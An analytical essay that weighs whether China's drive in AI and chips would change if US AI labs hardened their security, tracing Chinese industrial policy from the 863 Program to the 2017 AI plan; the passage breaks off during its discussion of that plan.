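# Does China's AI drive depend on what US labs do? The independent-drive argument against the arms-race spiral

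## The claim and the spiral account it challenges

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI). Americans disagree about how heavily to guard the companies, or labs, that build the strongest American models. Some analysts fear that heavy guarding will alarm China and speed up an arms race. The independent-drive argument against this view is that China set its goals in AI and chips early and for its own reasons, so it will pursue them at much the same pace however heavily American labs are guarded.

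Suppose that an American lab finishes a model well ahead of any other. It moves the model's weights (the learned numbers that let anyone who has the file run the model) into a data centre with military-level guards and no link to the internet. Its researchers get security clearances and stop discussing their work with outsiders. Two analysts who disagree about what drives China's AI effort would expect different responses. One expects officials in Beijing to see an AI company behaving as the atomic bomb laboratory did in 1943, conclude that Washington has begun a weapons project, and spend heavily on a project of their own. The other expects almost no response, because Chinese intelligence would lose a source but the five-year plan would stay the same.

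### What hardening a lab involves

Hardening means any measure that makes it harder to steal, copy or spy on a lab's models and research. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for it at length in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He distinguishes model weights from "algorithmic secrets," the methods a lab uses to train its models. Theft of weights matters most once models are very powerful, and he thought a stolen copy of GPT-4 would do little for China without the methods used to train it. Those methods need protection years sooner, and he judged that stealing them would be worth as much to China as having a computing cluster ten or more times larger.

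His long list of measures that would keep out a determined state includes data centres with no outside network connection and the physical security of a military base, for both training and running models. Researchers would work only in SCIFs, the sealed rooms where US officials handle classified material. They would accept intense vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. Several people would have to approve any code before it ran, and the National Security Agency would keep testing the defences by trying to break in.

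Milder versions exist. The research organisation RAND grades the security of model weights on a scale from SL1 to SL5, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the scale as influential. The undated forum post *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* placed most labs at SL2 or SL3, said that defending against top state attackers requires SL5, and estimated that reaching it would take perhaps five years of research. An article in the security magazine War on the Rocks (2025) says a full Manhattan Project may be unnecessary and proposes a tiered approach, with state-enforced secrecy only for particularly sensitive assets such as weights.

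Advocates of hardening make the comparison with the bomb as much as its critics do. Tschirhart and Stockton open AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) with Los Alamos, a town that appeared on no map and where families arrived under code names. They argue that guarding weights from foreign adversaries would take unprecedented security. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) If American advocates use Los Alamos to explain what they want, Chinese analysts may well make the same comparison.

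### The security dilemma and Jervis's two models

The fear of provoking China rests on an old idea in the study of international politics, the security dilemma. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) defines it as a situation in which many of the means a state uses to make itself safer make others less safe. Within a country, by contrast, people can protect themselves without threatening their neighbors, for example by putting bars on their windows. Britain between the world wars wanted a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy could also raid coasts and cut off colonies, so it threatened every state that had either, whatever Britain intended.

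No authority above states can enforce their promises, and even a government that trusts its rival today cannot be sure of that rival's next leader. Jervis used two games to show the consequences. In the Stag Hunt, hunters who cooperate catch a stag, which they all prefer, but a hunter who doubts the others will chase a rabbit instead. Each hunter's choice therefore depends on what he expects the others to do. In a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once, each player does best by defecting whatever the other does. If China is in a Stag Hunt, American conduct matters a great deal, because reassurance can change China's choice. According to the independent-drive argument, China is in a game where the American move hardly changes its own.

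In a 1976 book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, Jervis described two ways such rivalries go wrong. Stephen Van Evera's teaching notes on MIT OpenCourseWare present them as models of the same kind with opposite content. In the spiral model, one side's defensive measures frighten the other into taking its own, which frighten the first side in turn. In the deterrence model, the rival has its own aims, is encouraged by weakness and stops only when it meets firmness. Jervis later gave a good example of evidence for the deterrence model. *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (Jervis 2001) records that in 1946 the Soviet diplomat Maxim Litvinov privately told an American reporter that Moscow would answer Western concessions with further demands.

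The independent-drive argument resembles the deterrence model, and people often confuse the two, but they differ on how China would respond to American firmness. Under the deterrence model, firmness would check China, whereas under the independent-drive argument it would leave Chinese effort about the same.

| Account | If the US hardens its labs | If the US leaves them open |
|---|---|---|
| Spiral account | Chinese effort rises | Chinese effort stays lower |
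| Deterrence model | China becomes more cautious | China presses its advantage |
| Independent drive | Little change in effort | Little change in effort |

"Effort" here means what China puts in, which must be kept separate from what it achieves. A lab that stops a theft may well slow Chinese progress without changing how hard anyone in China tries.

Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* distinguishes tragedies from blunders. In a tragedy, a state knows that its defences threaten others but sees no other way to be safe. In a blunder, a state either threatens a rival in the false belief that threats bring obedience, or injures the rival's interests without noticing. The second kind occurred in 1950, when US forces approached the Yalu river and Washington failed to grasp that Beijing saw a vital interest in keeping them away. Hardening a lab is not a threat meant to extract obedience, so any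 spiral it started would be either a tragedy, with Washington aware of the alarm but unwilling to risk the weights, or a blunder like the one at the Yalu. The difference matters for policy because a government can correct a misunderstanding by explaining itself and studying the other side's fears, while in a tragedy it has to choose which danger to accept.

### How the spiral account reaches AI labs

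Applied to AI, the spiral account usually starts from what the winner would gain. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that some writers expect the first state with superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, to be able to dominate the world, and that this possibility alone could set off an intense security dilemma. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* argues that if such a system promises a decisive military advantage, China would rationally treat an American project to build it as an existential threat. Both works are about racing to build superintelligence, so extending their arguments to security measures at AI labs takes a further step.

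In that step, an observer reads secrecy as a sign of a race. Rendall and his co-authors doubt that the two countries are racing at present, partly because the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race have not yet appeared. By the same reasoning, an observer in Beijing could take Los Alamos-style secrecy at US labs as evidence that a race has started. Rendall and his co-authors add that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to once the story of a race takes hold.

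Secrecy also hides what a rival has, and people who cannot see that tend to assume the worst. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, secrecy and compartmentalization during the Cold War contributed to panics that encouraged arms racing, including the American "bomber gap" and "missile gap" and the Soviet fear of falling behind in biological weapons. A lab with no leaks would leave Chinese analysts with little to go on but assumptions.

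Lab security can also feed the spiral in a less familiar way, by making sabotage harder. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of deterrence in which each state holds back its most destabilising AI projects because rivals could wreck them. Security that keeps out thieves also keeps out saboteurs, which weakens this deterrence. Jervis made the general point in 1978 that a state others cannot hurt leaves them "few hostages for its good behavior". On this view, a hardened lab is more like the British navy than bars on a window. The security itself attacks nobody, but it protects a project that might threaten a rival, and the rival has lost a means of stopping it.

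But leaving labs poorly secured also risks escalation, a risk the spiral account does not always include. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* points out that spying shortens the leader's lead and probably raises enmity between competitors. In Aschenbrenner's worst case, China steals a model that can do AI research just as progress is about to accelerate. The American lead vanishes, and both sides have to race as fast as they can, with no time for safety. Jervis's own theory allows for this. He observed that states able to withstand being cheated need not respond to every ambiguous sign of threat, so a United States confident in its labs' security might be a calmer rival.

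### The independent-drive argument in steps

Set out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. China adopted its goals for chips and AI before the American measures in question.
2. China did not adopt those goals in response to how American labs guard their work.
3. So a change in lab security will not move the goals, or the effort behind them, by much.
4. So hardening costs little in escalation, and restraint (forgoing or reversing a measure in the hope that China will ease its own effort) earns little in return.

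No known publication makes the whole argument for lab security. Its parts come from people who are mostly arguing about something else.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, states the first step most clearly, though only for chips. FDD's *Why Export Controls Work* (2025) traces Chinese leader Xi Jinping's demand for technological self-reliance to long-standing Communist Party doctrine that "predates U.S. semiconductor controls". It cites the state chip fund that China set up in 2014 and the industrial plans that followed from 2015. FDD also makes half of the fourth step, again only for chips, when it forecasts that Beijing will "pocket" any relaxation of the controls. FDD writes with an advocate's confidence in this brief, which sets out to refute five myths and concedes little to the other side.

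The second step hardly needs defending. Beijing created its chip fund before any American company had a language model worth stealing, and even the 2017 AI plan came before the weights of such models were valuable targets. Neither policy could have been a response to US labs securing their weights. But because this premise is so easy to grant, it adds little to the argument.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the third step, which has little support. Andrew Lohn told the congressional commission on US–China relations that China appears to be running a different AI race from the one in which American companies chase AGI regardless of cost (Lohn 2026). If so, locking down an AGI lab may not affect what Beijing cares about most. But the same observation can also support the spiral account, because a country that has not yet committed itself to AGI has plenty of room to react. In 2024,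 Aschenbrenner thought the Chinese leadership was probably not yet fully convinced of AGI's importance, but he expected that to change. He urges labs to harden their security on the grounds that theft would be ruinous. He does not claim that Chinese effort is fixed, and such a claim would be hard to reconcile with his forecast.

It helps to write the matter down. Let Chinese effort be

E = D + R(a),

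where D is the independent drive, the part that would exist whatever the United States did, and R(a) is the reaction, the part that varies with American conduct a. (Lewis Fry Richardson, who built early mathematical models of arms races, gave both parts a place in his equations.) Evidence that China's goals are old tends to show that D is large. The third step needs something else, namely that R(a) barely changes when a is the hardening of labs. D and R(a) can both be large. A runner training for his own reasons may still speed up when he hears footsteps.

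The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, comes closest to a general statement of the claim that restraint earns little. It argues that China knows it trails in foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which other AI products are built, and in the hardware to run advanced AI, so it gains when others slow down while it tries to speed up. Events in September 2026 seem to fit. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on American labs to pace their progress. Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* reports that Beijing rejected the idea and that the state newspaper China Daily called it a "self-serving bid for profit". This seems weak evidence, because Washington had refused too, so China was rejecting a proposal rather than responding to actual restraint. Kendra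 Schaefer, the podcast's guest, also thinks that China takes AI risk seriously but objects to the premise that Chinese progress is the problem.

The argument also does not require China to be greedy or aggressive. Jervis describes a "deep" security dilemma in which both sides would settle for safety, but technology, shifting power or suspicion alone prevents either from reassuring the other. Conciliating a state in that position is as fruitless as appeasing an aggressor, so restraint would achieve as little with a frightened China as with an ambitious one. Hardening would still carry a risk, though, because a frightened state may react to each new defensive measure.

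Some doubts about lab security don't depend on it alarming China. In an undated forum post, *Hot Take*, Peter Jordan imagines a world in which anyone can steal any model. Few would invest there, because paying to train a model would bring no advantage. If theft were impossible, the first to reach AGI could dominate everyone else, so the incentive to race would be enormous. Each improvement in security should therefore make racing more attractive. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* extends the point to the rival, for whom losing becomes worse when it can no longer steal the winner's model. Jordan admits that his reasoning predicts little investment at current levels of security, yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion. Still, China could race harder for this reason even if it understood that the security was defensive, and showing that its AI goals are long-standing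 doesn't answer the argument.

### Four tests

In his 1976 book, Jervis advised people who argue about an adversary to ask what behaviour by that adversary would bear on their view. The SAASS Comps Prep Wiki, a study aid for students of strategy, quotes the passage. Readers can apply his advice to the independent-drive argument by asking four questions.

The first thing to check is whether the Chinese goal existed before the American action, since a later action cannot have caused an earlier goal. But a state can act because it expects a measure, and it can put new money into an old goal, so the date of a budget may be more informative than the date a goal was announced.

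The second test is content, meaning the reasons given in Chinese documents. Growth, an ageing workforce or national prestige would point to an independent drive, while foreign pressure would point to reaction. Self-reliance is hard to classify because it is a domestic goal that stems from fear of dependence on foreigners. Public documents are also written for an audience, so the reasons in them may not be the real ones. Jervis warned that the same hostile acts can come from hope of gain or fear of loss, and he directed Cold War scholars to the archives to find out which, but no such archives are open for current Chinese policy.

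The tightening test is whether China's effort grew faster after American pressure than before it. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, gives an example from chips, where China's programme to pool scarce computing power is partly a response to US export controls. Effort may rise out of fear, but it may also rise because a country has to make what it can no longer buy or copy (substitution), or because a government borrows a rival's idea. *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (Zafar, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Beijing was considering legal protection for its own models, and its headline described this as mirroring the American crackdown.

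The reverse test, loosening, is whether Chinese effort fell after the United States relaxed a measure. Such cases are the rarest, but they bear most directly on whether US restraint achieves anything. If effort does not fall, China's drive may be independent, or Beijing may have judged the relaxation too small or too easy to reverse.

The last two tests could give different results. Effort might rise under pressure and then stay high after the pressure ends. Restraint would then achieve little, as the fourth step claims, but hardening would have more than a little downside, so only half of the conclusion would hold.

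### Independent of lab security, or of the United States?

The claim that China's drive does not depend on lab security is much weaker than the claim that it does not depend on the United States, and it can be true even if the stronger claim is false. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* dates American efforts to hold back Chinese science and technology to the sanctions of 1989, after the killings around Tiananmen Square. It adds that some analysts believe these restrictions sped up China's progress by forcing it to rely on itself. Even if they are right, and Chinese self-reliance is entirely a reaction to American embargoes, it could still make no difference to Beijing whether a US lab secures its model weights.

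The weaker claim is enough to support the argument that hardening has little downside. It does not support the broader claim that American conduct in general has no effect on what China does, so a writer who has proved only the weaker claim cannot rely on the broader one.

The weaker claim holds only if Beijing views lab security separately from Washington's other measures, and it may not. *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, a commentary by the Chinese scholar Xiao, objects broadly to barriers that countries raise in the name of national security. The Trivium China Podcast reports a new Chinese complaint that bans on distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) prove the US is seeking technological hegemony. If Chinese officials treat lab security, licences and bans as a single policy, a measure that would alarm nobody by itself can still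 add to their grievances.

Evidence about chip controls applies only indirectly to lab security. Chip controls openly take away goods that Chinese firms were buying, while lab security is less visible and takes away only the chance to steal and spy. Lab security would therefore probably provoke China less. If so, a weak Chinese reaction to chip controls would be fairly good evidence for the independent-drive argument, while a strong reaction would leave the question of lab security open. This expectation could be wrong in one case, which the spiral account describes, where officials in Beijing see chip controls as trade policy but take the labs' sudden silence as a sign of a secret weapons project.

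## Chip self-reliance before the broad US controls, 1986–2016

The independent-drive argument is strongest for chips, because China was trying to make its own long before the US broadly tried to stop it. The US sanctioned the Chinese telecoms firms ZTE and Huawei in 2018 and 2019, and in October 2022 it restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to all of China. *Chinese Semiconductor Industrial Policy* (VerWey, 2019) begins its account of Chinese planning with a science plan for 1956–1967 that made semiconductors a priority. By 1965 China's chip industry was well ahead of Taiwan's and South Korea's, but the Cultural Revolution undid most of that progress. An American researcher who visited a Shanghai factory in the mid-1980s found it making chips that were 10 to 15 years out of date.

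### The 863 Program

On 3 March 1986 four senior scientists sent China's leader, Deng Xiaoping, a proposal for keeping up with the world's most important new technologies. According to Liu (2019), in *863计划*, a Chinese magazine history, they argued that high technology decides how strong a country is, that money cannot buy genuine high technology, and that a country that starts late may never recover. Deng replied within two days, telling officials to decide quickly. The leadership issued the plan that November and named it 863 after the year and month of the proposal.

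The programme covered seven fields, including information technology, according to the Shanghai news site Kankanews. It aimed to follow the international frontier and narrow the gap, seeking breakthroughs only where China already had some advantage. The encyclopedia entry *Program 863* puts state funding at around 11 billion yuan over three five-year plans, or well under a billion yuan a year for all seven fields. The entry lists the Loongson computer processors and the Tianhe supercomputers among the results.

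The 863 programme's origin counts against calling it independent. In 1983 Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", a project to shoot down nuclear missiles in flight. China Daily's *Program's origin began at symposium in Hebei* (2021) describes a meeting in July 1985, eight months before the letter, where Chinese space officials discussed possible responses to Star Wars. Zhan (2024), in *美国"星球大战"计划与中国国防战略的转型*, argues that China at first criticised Star Wars, then quickly changed its position after the scientists wrote to the leadership, and launched 863.

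Other evidence points to a wider motive. Liu mentions Star Wars alongside Eureka, a European research programme, and a ten-year Japanese science policy, and the summary of the letter itself mentions none of them. The official account, China's Ministry of Science and Technology's *National High-tech R&D Program (863 Program)*, gives global technological competition as the reason and does not mention Star Wars. Even at the 1985 meeting, the space scientist Ren Xinmin argued for a Chinese space station as a symbol of true global power, a reason that would have applied without an American missile shield.

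The 863 Program therefore looks partly like a reaction to a rival's ambition. Star Wars was a very large American project that Washington described as defensive, and it took no technology away from China. This makes it a closer match than any export ban to the spiral account's fear about AI labs. If officials in Beijing took a hardened lab for the start of a national project, they would be reading it roughly as their predecessors read Star Wars.

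### Projects 908 and 909

In the 1990s planners gave most of the money to a few companies and sent them to find foreign partners. Project 908, part of the five-year plan for 1991–95, put 2 billion yuan (about $377 million at the time) into Huajing, a chipmaker in Wuxi. Planners wanted to make it a leading firm that designed and made its own chips, with technology from the American company Lucent. VerWey reports that the project took eight years to get from idea to reality. It used old equipment, and by the time its chips went on sale, they lagged behind those of the industry's leaders.

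Project 909, under the next five-year plan, was meant to produce an internationally competitive firm using Chinese engineers and Chinese designs. The chosen company, Huahong, put $500 million into a joint venture with Japan's NEC, which put in $200 million. This time production started on schedule, largely because NEC copied the layout of one of its existing plants and staffed the new one mainly with Japanese engineers. Chinese engineers learned little from this arrangement. When the memory chip market slumped, the venture lost 700 million yuan in one year, and Huahong later changed its partner and its business.

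Beijing's commitment to chip self-reliance then weakened. Naughton (2021), in *The Turning Point*, records that the government of Zhu Rongji, premier from 1998 to 2003, ended state projects in chip fabrication, nuclear reactors and large airliners because it preferred to leave such choices to the market. The trade analyst Yinug writes that in 2000 Beijing "dramatically reoriented" its chip policy towards attracting foreign investment. SMIC, China's most advanced chipmaker, dates from this more open period. A Taiwanese veteran of Texas Instruments founded it in Shanghai in 2000 as a wholly foreign-owned company, and it grew with the help of tax holidays, state bank loans and engineers returning from abroad.

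Chinese self-reliance in chips has varied since the 1950s. It weakened around 2000 because of domestic economic policy, while Washington was, if anything, making trade with China easier.

### The 2006 science plan

Beijing changed course again in 2006 with a science and technology plan that ran to 2020 under the slogan "indigenous innovation". The plan aimed to make China a world leader in science by 2050 (Cao, Suttmeier and Simon 2006, *China's 15-year science and technology plan*). One of its few numerical targets was to cut China's dependence on foreign technology to 30% by 2020. It also created sixteen state-funded "megaprojects", which revived all three areas that Zhu had dropped.

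Two megaprojects concerned chips. One, with an estimated 100 billion yuan in funding, covered core electronics, general-purpose chips and basic software. The other, with 18 billion yuan, was meant to bring 90-nanometre manufacturing to industrial scale and acquire the key technology for 45-nanometre production. Engineers measure chip generations in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. Naughton's figures come from Chinese press reports because the government has never published full accounts.

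Spending began slowly. In 2008, two years after the plan, outlays on all the megaprojects totalled 6 billion yuan. They jumped to 33 billion in 2009 because Beijing sped up the megaprojects as part of its stimulus during the global financial crisis. Spending then levelled off at around 45 to 50 billion a year.

This episode seems to me the most instructive of the period for the argument, because the effort rose more than fivefold in a year for reasons unrelated to any American technology measure. In the equation E = D + R(a), the independent part D can therefore change a good deal by itself, which supports the claim that China has its own reasons. It also means that when Chinese spending rises after an American measure, something else happening in China that year could be the cause.

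PwC figures that VerWey reproduces show Chinese chip output more than quadrupling, from $12.6 billion in 2006 to $57.5 billion in 2015. But consumption grew from $59.5 billion to $175.5 billion over the same years, mainly because Chinese factories assemble so much of the world's electronics. The gap between output and consumption therefore widened from about $47 billion to $118 billion.

### The chip outline, the Big Fund and Made in China 2025

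In June 2014 the government issued its most detailed outline for the chip industry to date, and in September it set up a national investment fund, soon known as the Big Fund. MERICS's *China’s drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* puts the first round at 139 billion yuan. The often-quoted figure of $150 billion was the goal for national and local funds combined. By 2017 the national fund had secured roughly $21 billion. Its largest shareholder was the Ministry of Finance, followed by an arm of the China Development Bank and the state tobacco company.

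The fund was supposed to buy foreign companies as well as build factories at home. Its record is mixed. It invested in SMIC and YMTC, now China's top memory-chip maker, but also in Tsinghua Unigroup, which collapsed.

Made in China 2025, a plan to make Chinese firms world leaders in ten manufacturing industries, followed in May 2015. Its best-known targets were for 40% of "core basic components and key basic materials" across all manufacturing to be supplied domestically by 2020, and 70% by 2025. Many writers treat these as chip targets, but chips are only part of that group. No agreed figure shows how far China met the targets for such a mixed group of goods.

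China fell far short of the 40% target if it is applied to chips. The market research firm IC Insights estimated that chips made in China met about 16% of Chinese demand in 2020, and that chips from companies headquartered in China met only about 6%. *China's Strive for Self-Reliance in Advanced Technology* (China-US Focus, 2025) puts the country's self-sufficiency in chipmaking equipment at 13.6% in 2024, against a goal of about 50% for 2025.

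A separate technical roadmap from October 2015 set non-binding goals for chips themselves. It called for Chinese design and manufacturing to be one or two generations behind the leaders by 2020, and for the main parts of the industry to reach an advanced international level by 2030. China did better by this looser standard. In 2019, VerWey described the gap as "at least two generations" in one paper and as one to two generations in its sequel.

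### Which American controls came later?

All these programmes began before 2018, so none of them can be a response to the ZTE or Huawei sanctions. The Big Fund was already more than two years old when Donald Trump's first term began. China-US Focus presents the fund as partly a response to American export curbs, which it says accelerated the fund, but the same article dates those curbs to Trump's first term.

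However, the claim that Chinese policy "predates" US chip controls is true only of the recent controls, because American restrictions of some kind had existed all along. When Chinese scientists drew up the plan of 1956, the United States had a complete ban on trade with China. During the 1970s and 1980s, a Western committee called CoCom blocked exports of advanced chip technology to China. A voluntary arrangement replaced it in 1996. In a second paper, published a month after the first, VerWey quotes a 2002 US government report that describes American export agencies as keeping China two generations behind the state of the art.

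These older controls influenced whom China worked with more clearly than whether it wanted a chip industry. When Huahong was choosing a partner for Project 909, it passed over bids from IBM and Rockwell because it feared that Washington would not let them export the equipment, and chose NEC. But the controls seem to have been weak. CoCom withheld machines that Chinese factories could not have used, and in the 1990s Chinese firms mostly wanted older equipment, which they could often get from Europe or Japan if the Americans refused. Lucent's venture with Huajing went ahead unaffected. VerWey judges that US controls "may have sharpened China's resolve", and I would not put it more strongly than that.

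However, *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025) notes that from the 1990s Washington's policy was to approve exports for civilian use and refuse those that would directly strengthen the Chinese military. Chinese planners could therefore know before the 2022 rules that the United States would withhold chips when it thought they mattered for war.

### Import bills, catching up and fear

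Chinese leaders mostly cited growth and status as reasons for chip self-reliance. China's trade deficit in chips grew from $144 billion in 2013 to $193 billion in 2017. A chip shortage would also hold back other industries in the national plans, such as electric cars. The Washington think tank ITIF argues in *Moore's Law Under Attack* (2021) that Beijing targeted chips because its firms were still weak there, unlike in solar panels or high-speed rail.

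Premier Wen Jiabao argued for catching up in 2009, when he was looking for a lasting use for the stimulus money. He claimed that great technological breakthroughs follow great crises, and that the countries that master them end up ahead. China, he said, had missed four such revolutions since the 1700s, an argument that rests on Chinese history and has little to do with American policy.

Fear of dependence is the hardest reason to place in either category, because a government can hold it for decades without any new American measure, yet American conduct can ease or worsen it. VerWey's second paper reports that the Chinese government regards reliance on foreign chips as a serious security weakness, since a foreign supplier could hide a back door in them for spying. *China Drive for Indigenous Innovation* (2011), a business report, describes the campaign that began with the 2006 plan as resting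 on "mutual mistrust" between China and the US.

In June 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how widely the agency collected data, including through a programme called PRISM. VerWey writes that PRISM "directly implicated" Intel, Qualcomm and IBM, although the slides Snowden leaked named internet companies such as Google and Microsoft. The chip outline came out a year later, so the timing is consistent with a reaction to the disclosures. But worry about back doors had pushed the Chinese military towards its own chips for decades, and the megaprojects were already paying for chip development. The disclosures probably made that worry worse, and I think they added urgency and perhaps money in 2014, but it is impossible to tell how much from the dates alone.

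### Tianhe-2 and a refused takeover

The clearest American refusal of the period concerned Tianhe-2, a supercomputer that a Chinese military university built with Intel processors. It became the world's fastest in June 2013. In February 2015 the US Commerce Department cited work related to nuclear weapons when it put the university and three supercomputing centres on the Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a licence to receive American technology. It also refused Intel permission to supply chips for an upgrade. In June 2016 another Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place. It used Chinese-designed processors and was nearly three times as fast as Tianhe-2.

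The refusal probably did not produce the Chinese chip. Designing a processor and building a supercomputer around it takes years, and an earlier chip from the same family was already running a Chinese supercomputer in 2011. The upgrade of Tianhe-2 is a better example of a reaction, because its builders used accelerator chips of their own design in place of the Intel parts they could no longer buy.

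Similarly, in memory chips, Tsinghua Unigroup offered $23 billion for the American company Micron, but the bid failed over US national security concerns. After this and other failed acquisition attempts, the company concentrated on the domestic memory industry and put $24 billion into YMTC.

In both cases the buyers already wanted the technology and would have preferred the American product. When they could not have it, money and engineers went into a Chinese substitute. The American refusal didn't change the goal, but it increased the domestic effort. The independent-drive argument can't explain that increase if it treats a long-standing goal as proof that effort is fixed. Neither case applies easily to lab security, though, because Intel and Micron had something for sale.

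### What "predates" proves

The best evidence for an independent drive in this period is the increase in chip funding that began in 2014. VerWey cites an estimate that before 2014, central and local governments spent about 100 billion yuan ($14.7 billion) on chips in each five-year plan. By 2017, the national and local chip funds had raised around $100 billion between them. That total is overstated, because the funds invested in one another and some inflated the value of their activities. Even heavily discounted, it is a large increase, and it came before the broad US controls, so China began spending heavily on chips without needing them as a prompt.

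The missed targets could mean that China made little effort, or that it tried hard and failed. Project 908 had money but produced outdated chips, and VerWey blames the wider record on badly directed funds and a shortage of skilled engineers, neither of which shows a lack of will. The spending figures are better evidence that China's effort fell short of its ambition. In 2008 it had a published goal of reducing its dependence on foreign technology and two chip megaprojects with large budgets on paper, but total spending on all sixteen megaprojects was an amount that Naughton rightly treats as tiny relative to the economy.

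This limits how much the age of the goal can support the argument. A government that has funded a goal only lightly for decades has plenty of room to spend more when something frightens it. The two later rounds of the Big Fund, at 204 and 340 billion yuan, were each larger than the first. An article in the journal American Affairs describes a later surge in chip support as a response that built on policies "in development for more than a decade". Those policies made the surge easier because Beijing already had the fund, the companies and the plans in place.

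China's long pursuit of self-reliance in chips doesn't show that it sought the same in AI. MERICS describes the emphasis on self-reliant AI as a "relatively recent turn" and attributes it to American controls, noting that official documents used to call for international cooperation. A claim that China's AI goals are independent therefore needs evidence separate from the chip history, starting with the 2017 plan.

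## The 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan

On 20 July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. This was more than five years before Washington restricted advanced chips for all of China, so advocates of the independent-drive argument can cite the plan for AI as they cite the 2014 Big Fund for chips. The plan shows that Beijing already wanted to lead in AI in 2017. It is much weaker evidence that Beijing wanted to do without foreigners, because the drafters counted on foreign researchers, companies and laboratories. The drafters were also reacting in part to events abroad, but the events on record were a board game played in public and strategies published by foreign governments, and none involved a laboratory that kept secrets.

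### Three stages

The plan sets goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030, including a minimum size for the AI industry by each date. The figures below come from the *Full Translation* (2017) by DigiChina, a project that translates Chinese technology policy.

| By | Intended standing | Core AI industry (yuan) | Related industries (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with advanced countries | Over 150 billion | Over 1 trillion |
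| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies | Over 400 billion | Over 5 trillion |
| 2030 | World-leading overall, main centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion | Over 10 trillion |

One trillion yuan was about $150 billion at the time. The core targets imply growth of a little over 20% a year throughout. Such round numbers probably did not come from a detailed forecast. DigiChina's later retrospective, *AI Policy and China*, suggests that the plan's drafters might themselves call them "educated guesses".

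The plan never defines the core industry, so any official output figure for 2025 is hard to compare with the 400 billion yuan target. Counting only companies that sell AI software gives a far smaller total than including phones, drones and cars that use AI, and the plan's list of new AI industries includes all of these. Even with an agreed definition, output in 2025 would be poor evidence of an independent drive. By then China had been under the broad chip controls for three years, and growth could reflect its response to them as well as the original plan. The 2020 target is a better test because it came due before those controls, but output mostly measures what customers bought rather than how hard the state tried.

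The plan calls for China to lead in a wide range of technologies with practical uses, including speech recognition, self-driving ships, robots for polar exploration, smart fisheries and software to help courts deal with evidence. It barely mentions AGI. What is now the usual Chinese term for AGI appears once in the Chinese text, in a box of research topics, and the English translation renders it as "common AI".

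### Growth, control and competition

The New Generation AI Development Plan begins with a survey of China's situation. Its first reason for acting is that AI had become "a new focus of international competition". It says the major developed countries were treating AI as a strategy for competitiveness and national security, issuing plans and strengthening their hold on talent and technical standards, while China's own position had become more complex. The second reason is growth, because the economy had entered what Chinese officials called a "new normal" of slower expansion. The plan then turns to an ageing population, pressure on the environment and "social governance", the official term for managing society. It says AI could detect changes in group psychology early enough for the authorities to act, and so help to keep society stable.

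On the content test, the evidence is therefore mixed. China has an ageing population and a ruling party that wants to monitor its citizens, so it would have had uses for AI regardless of who else was building it. The competition passage appears to be a reaction to foreign strategies, since it describes them. It also comes before growth, which weakens the case that the plan is purely domestic. But most of the document concerns industry, research and public services. Closer ties between civilian and military research are one of six main tasks and take up a single paragraph.

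### Foreign labs as partners

The drafters never named the United States. American coverage supplied the name, most bluntly in Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017).

The plan also does not mention how foreign laboratories guard their work. The Chinese word for keeping secrets appears once in the text, in a line about studying how AI will affect national security and the protection of secrets, presumably China's own.

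Where the plan mentions foreign laboratories, it favours working with them. It encourages Chinese teams to cooperate with the world's best AI institutions, and Chinese companies to buy or invest in foreign companies and open research centres abroad. It also invites foreign companies to set up research centres in China and calls for using state recruitment schemes to attract top scientists. One of its four basic principles is "open-source and open".

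This fits what MERICS observed about older official documents, which called for international cooperation in AI. It also makes the plan harder to use in an argument about hardening. The drafters apparently didn't consider lab security, but they were counting on foreign labs being open. If American labs later close themselves off, an official carrying out the plan has to find people and methods elsewhere and probably spend more at home. Something similar happened in chips when Washington blocked the Intel processors for Tianhe-2.

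In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, a commentary published with their translation of the plan, Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017) noted that Chinese investment in Silicon Valley AI start-ups was already feeding an American debate about stricter screening of foreign purchases. Elsa Kania, who wrote that part, expected China to depend less on foreign sources as its own abilities grew. If she was right, some move towards self-reliance would have followed without any new American measure, which supports the independent-drive argument.

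### AlphaGo, the White House and the drafting

Engineers and companies were pressing for a national AI programme before the leadership took it up. In 2015 Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, proposed a "China Brain" project with heavy state investment in AI, and he was willing to take military money for it. Kania's *China’s AI Agenda Advances* (The Diplomat, early 2018) notes that the eventual plan resembles his proposal. The drafters also built on AI strategy research led by Pan Yunhe of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. The academy called the coming generation of the technology "AI 2.0", meaning AI that draws on the internet, sensors and very large amounts of data. Its case for AI 2.0 relied heavily on the needs of Chinese cities, factories and hospitals, although it also cited AlphaGo.

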